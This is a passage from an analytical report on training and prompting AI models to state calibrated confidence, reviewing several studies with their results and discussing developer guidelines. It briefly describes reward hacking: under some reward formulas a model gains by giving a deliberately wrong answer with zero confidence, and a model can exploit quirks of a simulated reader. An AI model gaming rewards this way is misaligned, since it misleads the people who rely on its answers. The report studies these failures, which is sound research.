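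Training can change which answers get high percentages in the first place. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model write an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The model earns one point if the answer is right, minus the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

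$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise. If the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.9 gives an average reward of 0.27, and stating 0.6 gives 0.36. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.6 in both cases, so it would not favor stating 0.6.

The term $p^2$ grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every reward for calibration has this property. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and be perfectly calibrated. Whether that pays depends on the formula:

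| Reward | Best guess, 60% likely to be right, stated honestly | Deliberately wrong answer, stated confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Minus the squared error only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the squared error | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the logarithmic loss | −0.07 | 0 |

The second and fourth rewards give the deliberately wrong answer a higher score. With the logarithmic loss, an honest guess scores higher than a deliberate error only if it is more than about 65% likely to be right. Giving correctness more weight lowers this threshold, but Damani and colleagues prove that no finite weight solves the problem, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. If the penalty has an upper limit, as with squared error, a large enough weight always solves the problem.

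The proof describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Wang, Luo and colleagues showed that training has little effect on percentages that a model almost never writes. Damani and colleagues therefore tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The table compares the resulting model with one given ordinary training on correctness, and with a separate model that learned to predict when the ordinarily trained model was right.

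| | Correctness only | Correctness only, plus a second model for confidence | Correctness minus the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, same kind of question | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other question sets | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
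| AUROC, six other question sets | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the ECE equals the share of wrong answers (37% and 46%), so the model must have stated close to 100% for nearly every answer. On familiar questions, the new reward cut the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but always stating 63%, the share of correct answers, would have cut it to 0.23. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model no longer being overconfident, and a smaller part came from it better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

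On unfamiliar questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is still large, at 21 points. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one of these questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also tended to add up to more than 100%.

On maths problems, training with the new reward and using a second model both gave an ECE of 0.10, but the second model had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). However, a second model takes more compute to run, and its estimate would still have to be added to the reply.

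The model also wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence, but this improved its calibration less than the reward did. Asking the ordinarily trained model for such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

This training narrows $f-m$ for percentages. It does not change how people interpret "likely", so $m-r$ stays the same if a chatbot later turns the number into a word.

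### Matching hedges to internal confidence

Eikema and colleagues train a model to hedge according to its own uncertainty, without using an answer key. They sample ten answers to each of 5,654 questions about obscure people and things, and estimate the confidence of each answer from the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. They pick a hedge from a table based on a review of how people interpret such phrases. An answer with a confidence of 40–55% gets "possible", one with 55–70% gets "likely", and one above 90% gets "certain". Another model adds the hedge to the sentence, and they train the original model on the results.

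After training, the faithfulness score of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78. It did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model would average by calling every answer "about an even chance". But the trained model's hedges ranged from "impossible" to "certain", and using them at random in the same proportions would have scored about 0.63. Its wording therefore follows its internal confidence to a fair degree.

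The table of hedges creates a different problem. The trained model called 34% of its answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible", because it would have given a different answer most of the time. When asked about a film's director, it replied in one sample, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A person would read this as a denial rather than a low-confidence guess. "My guess is Roger Michell, but I'm probably wrong" would express similar doubt and still answer the question. Teigen describes this difference in direction, which a table cannot capture if it gives each phrase only a number.

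If all ten answers repeat the same myth, this method trains the model to call the myth "certain". Eikema and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that other stages of training should make the model's beliefs accurate. Their method aligns the model's stated confidence with its internal confidence, and the human table is meant to keep $m-r$ small. The method does not correct $f-m$ where the internal confidence is wrong.

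Expressing uncertainty in words seems to work almost as well as stating a number. A version that predicted the confidence as a number scored 0.81, and a version with a different list of hedges scored 0.80.

### Training on a simulated reader

A long answer may contain a dozen claims, each with its own hedge, so it has no single confidence to check. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead calls a model calibrated if people who read its text can then give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions. This definition targets $f-r$ directly.

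"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes training Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model since replaced by newer ones, in two steps. In the first, Claude 2 merged eight sampled paragraphs on a topic into one, adding confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared in the eight. Llama trained on 10,000 such requests and summaries, which taught it to write sentences like "I estimate with 75% confidence that..."

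In the second step, Llama wrote a paragraph on the subject of a trivia question. A simulated reader read the paragraph and assigned a probability to each possible answer, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. For example, if the question asks for a book and the reader puts 60% on one book and 30% on another, the reward is ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the first is correct and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if the second is. A pair of smaller models, trained to imitate how Claude reads, served as the reader to save computing time.

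A logarithmic reward is safe here, although it failed as a reward for a model's confidence in its own answer. If Llama wrote a deliberately wrong paragraph and marked it as worthless, the reader would put almost no probability on the correct answer, and the reward would be very low. Llama gets a higher reward by naming the plausible answers and dividing the probability sensibly among them.

Band and colleagues compared the result with a Llama model that they had trained to get facts right but not to express confidence:

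| Material | Reader | ECE, trained for facts only | ECE, trained on the simulated reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | People | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Trivia | Claude | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Science exam questions | Claude | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | Claude | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | Claude | 0.60 | 0.27 |

In the test with people, both models were right about 60% of the time. The comparison model did not hedge, so readers treated its answers as certain, and its error is the share of answers it got wrong. Much of the improvement therefore comes from expressing any doubt at all. The first step alone reduced the error for human readers to 0.16, and the second reduced it to 0.12. Readers' probabilities also covered a wide range and stayed close to the observed frequencies, so the model was not just repeating its average accuracy. The error roughly doubled or tripled on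 material unlike the trivia the model had trained on.

Readers also respond to tone and detail, which no list of hedges covers. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, include these signals by training on whether a listener accepts an answer. A "speaker" model gave ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A "listener" model saw each reply with the answer itself blanked out, so that it had to judge the wording, and estimated whether to accept it. The researchers then ranked the outcomes:

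1. A right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects
2. A right answer that the listener rejects
3. A wrong answer that the listener accepts

The method pairs replies to the same question and trains the speaker to make the higher-ranked reply more likely. With the simulated listener, the AUROC of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 0.54 to 0.74, but its calibration error fell only from 0.15 to 0.12. The small drop in calibration error is consistent with the training, because a reward for acceptance or rejection does little to teach a model to distinguish a 75% chance from a 95% one. The method helps readers decide what to believe more than it helps them estimate a probability.

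Five people then judged replies to 100 trivia questions. The researchers dropped the cases where a participant knew the answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Other replies rejected | 10 | 24 |

Participants accepted about half as many wrong answers from the trained model as from the original, and almost the same number of right ones. The drop in wrong answers may be mainly due to the model declining to answer more often, rather than to better hedging. In a separate test of 1,000 questions, it declined 25% of the time, compared with 1% before training. At the same rate, about 20 replies in the human test would have contained no answer to accept, enough to account for the whole drop. Declining is still useful, since the model did so mostly on questions that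 the original got wrong, but it gives the reader no probability.

The trained model also learned to sound more authoritative when it was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave a confidence of 100% and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users may find this tone rude. The model's increased persuasiveness is also a risk on unfamiliar subjects, where it may judge its own accuracy less well.

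### Rewriting the finished answer

Training requires access to the model's parameters, which most companies that build on a commercial chatbot do not have. Yeh and colleagues instead correct the wording of a finished answer in four steps:

1. They sample 20 answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and take an answer from the largest group. The size of that group gives a confidence. Token probabilities or the answer's own wording can serve instead.
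2. They correct the confidence with Platt scaling, using the first 30% of the question set.
3. They look up the five hedges whose usual interpretation comes closest to the corrected confidence, in both its average and its spread.
4. Another model rewrites the answer with those hedges as a guide.

To build the list of hedges, they had a model insert each phrase into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small language models scored each sentence three times for how confident it sounded, giving up to 180 scores per phrase. The method works like the wording rule of Steyvers and colleagues, but with a far larger vocabulary. Duan and colleagues kept a model's words and changed the values attached to them, whereas this method keeps the values and changes the words, which is more useful for a reader who takes the words in their ordinary sense.

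Across five open models, rewriting based on agreement among the samples reduced calibration error by 50% on exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions about common misconceptions. When the rewriting model received the target distribution without the list of hedges, it preserved the content equally well but its wording followed the target less closely, so even a strong model apparently benefits from being told which phrases suggest a given probability.

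Rewriting is meant to reduce $f-r$, and it can do so even if the original model is overconfident. It requires questions with known answers to fit the correction. It also depends on how well three small models approximate a human reader, because those models both supplied the values for the hedges and graded the rewritten answers.

### Whether simulated readers read as people do

Training a model with a simulated reader calibrates its text for that reader, who may interpret words differently from people. If the simulation assigns "likely" a probability of 80% and people read it as 70%, the text will be miscalibrated for people. Training can also produce wording that exploits quirks of the simulation, so Band and colleagues penalised their model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

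The best reply to this objection is the test with people, in which the error fell from 0.40 to 0.12 even though the reward had involved no people. This is good evidence that the training carries over to at least some human readers, but the test conditions limit the claim. Band and colleagues told participants to interpret the text literally and ignore what they already knew. Most of the confidence statements were percentages, so there was little to interpret. Participants reported the probability that the text conveyed, not what they would have believed after reading it in ordinary use.

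The choice of participants probably favoured the simulation as well. Of 117 people who took a first test, 32 passed, and the best 15 of those did the main task. The researchers then removed five people whose agreement with Claude had dropped sharply, along with their answers. Some of the five may have been careless, but this criterion also excludes attentive people who read the text differently from Claude. Even after the removal, the correlation between people's and Claude's readings of the trained model's confidence was 0.63, compared with 0.89 between one person's readings and another's in a small sample.

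In the experiment by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, human participants' responses matched the simulated listener's for wrong answers but not for right ones. After training, the simulated listener accepted 55% of right answers, down from 76%, while human participants accepted 81%, down from 84%. The simulation apparently overestimated how often hedging would lead people to reject right answers.

The evidence on how people would read the rewritten statements is indirect. The three model readers' scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings of other sentences, but their prompt contained human ratings of common phrases from the same source, which may have raised that figure. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference. A simulated reader that scored every phrase 15 points above the human reading would have a correlation of 1, yet it would lead the rewriter to choose phrases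 that convey too little confidence to people.

Simulated readers are therefore reasonable for training models, but they are a poor final test of probabilities expressed in words. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would show people rewritten answers that express probability only in words, on subjects they do not know, and compare the readers' own probability estimates with the outcomes.

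### A number beside the word

A chatbot could avoid much of this difficulty by adding a number in brackets, as in "unlikely (about 2%)". This was the only format that clearly helped readers in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which listeners tended to prefer numbers while speakers tended to prefer words. In that research, speakers also leaned towards numbers in medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can have serious consequences.

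Adding a percentage to a probability word closes most of the gap between what the model means and what the reader understands ($m-r$), but it helps only if the percentage is close to the observed frequency. Suppose a model calls a side effect "unlikely" and means 2%, but 20% of patients get it. A patient who reads "unlikely" as 20% is right by luck, and adding "about 2%" would make that patient's estimate 18 percentage points too low. Developers should therefore check or correct the percentages before displaying them.

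"A 62% chance" implies a precision that few of the models tested so far could justify, so "about 60%" or "50–70%" would be more honest. Some readers have trouble with percentages, which is a reason to keep a word such as "likely" alongside the number, although for side effects the trial by Knapp, Gardner and Woolf favours the number alone.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, to acknowledge when it does not know something, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. In this report's terms, these requests cover both outcome calibration and faithfulness.

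In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to express uncertainty when doing so would affect what the user does, and to use conversational language instead of percentages unless the user asked for a number. It ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. It retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, so the 2025 instructions are best read as what OpenAI asked of its earlier models.

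Ranking a model's possible results from best to worst does not determine when it should hedge. Suppose a confident right answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.5, declining to answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. The model then does best by answering confidently above a 75% chance of being right, hedging between 50% and 75%, and declining below 50%. If a confident wrong answer loses 1 point instead of 2, the ranking is the same, but hedging is never the best choice, and the model should answer confidently above 50% and decline below it. How much worse a confident error is than a hedged one depends on the subject, and the difference is far greater for a drug dose than for a film's director.

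Developers also have a commercial reason to improve models' probability statements. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged held up better. But neither the constitution nor the 2025 Model Spec specifies what probability a phrase such as "I think" or "probably" should stand for, as the intelligence agencies' scales do for "likely", so a model could follow either document closely and still use "probably" for a different probability than its readers assume.
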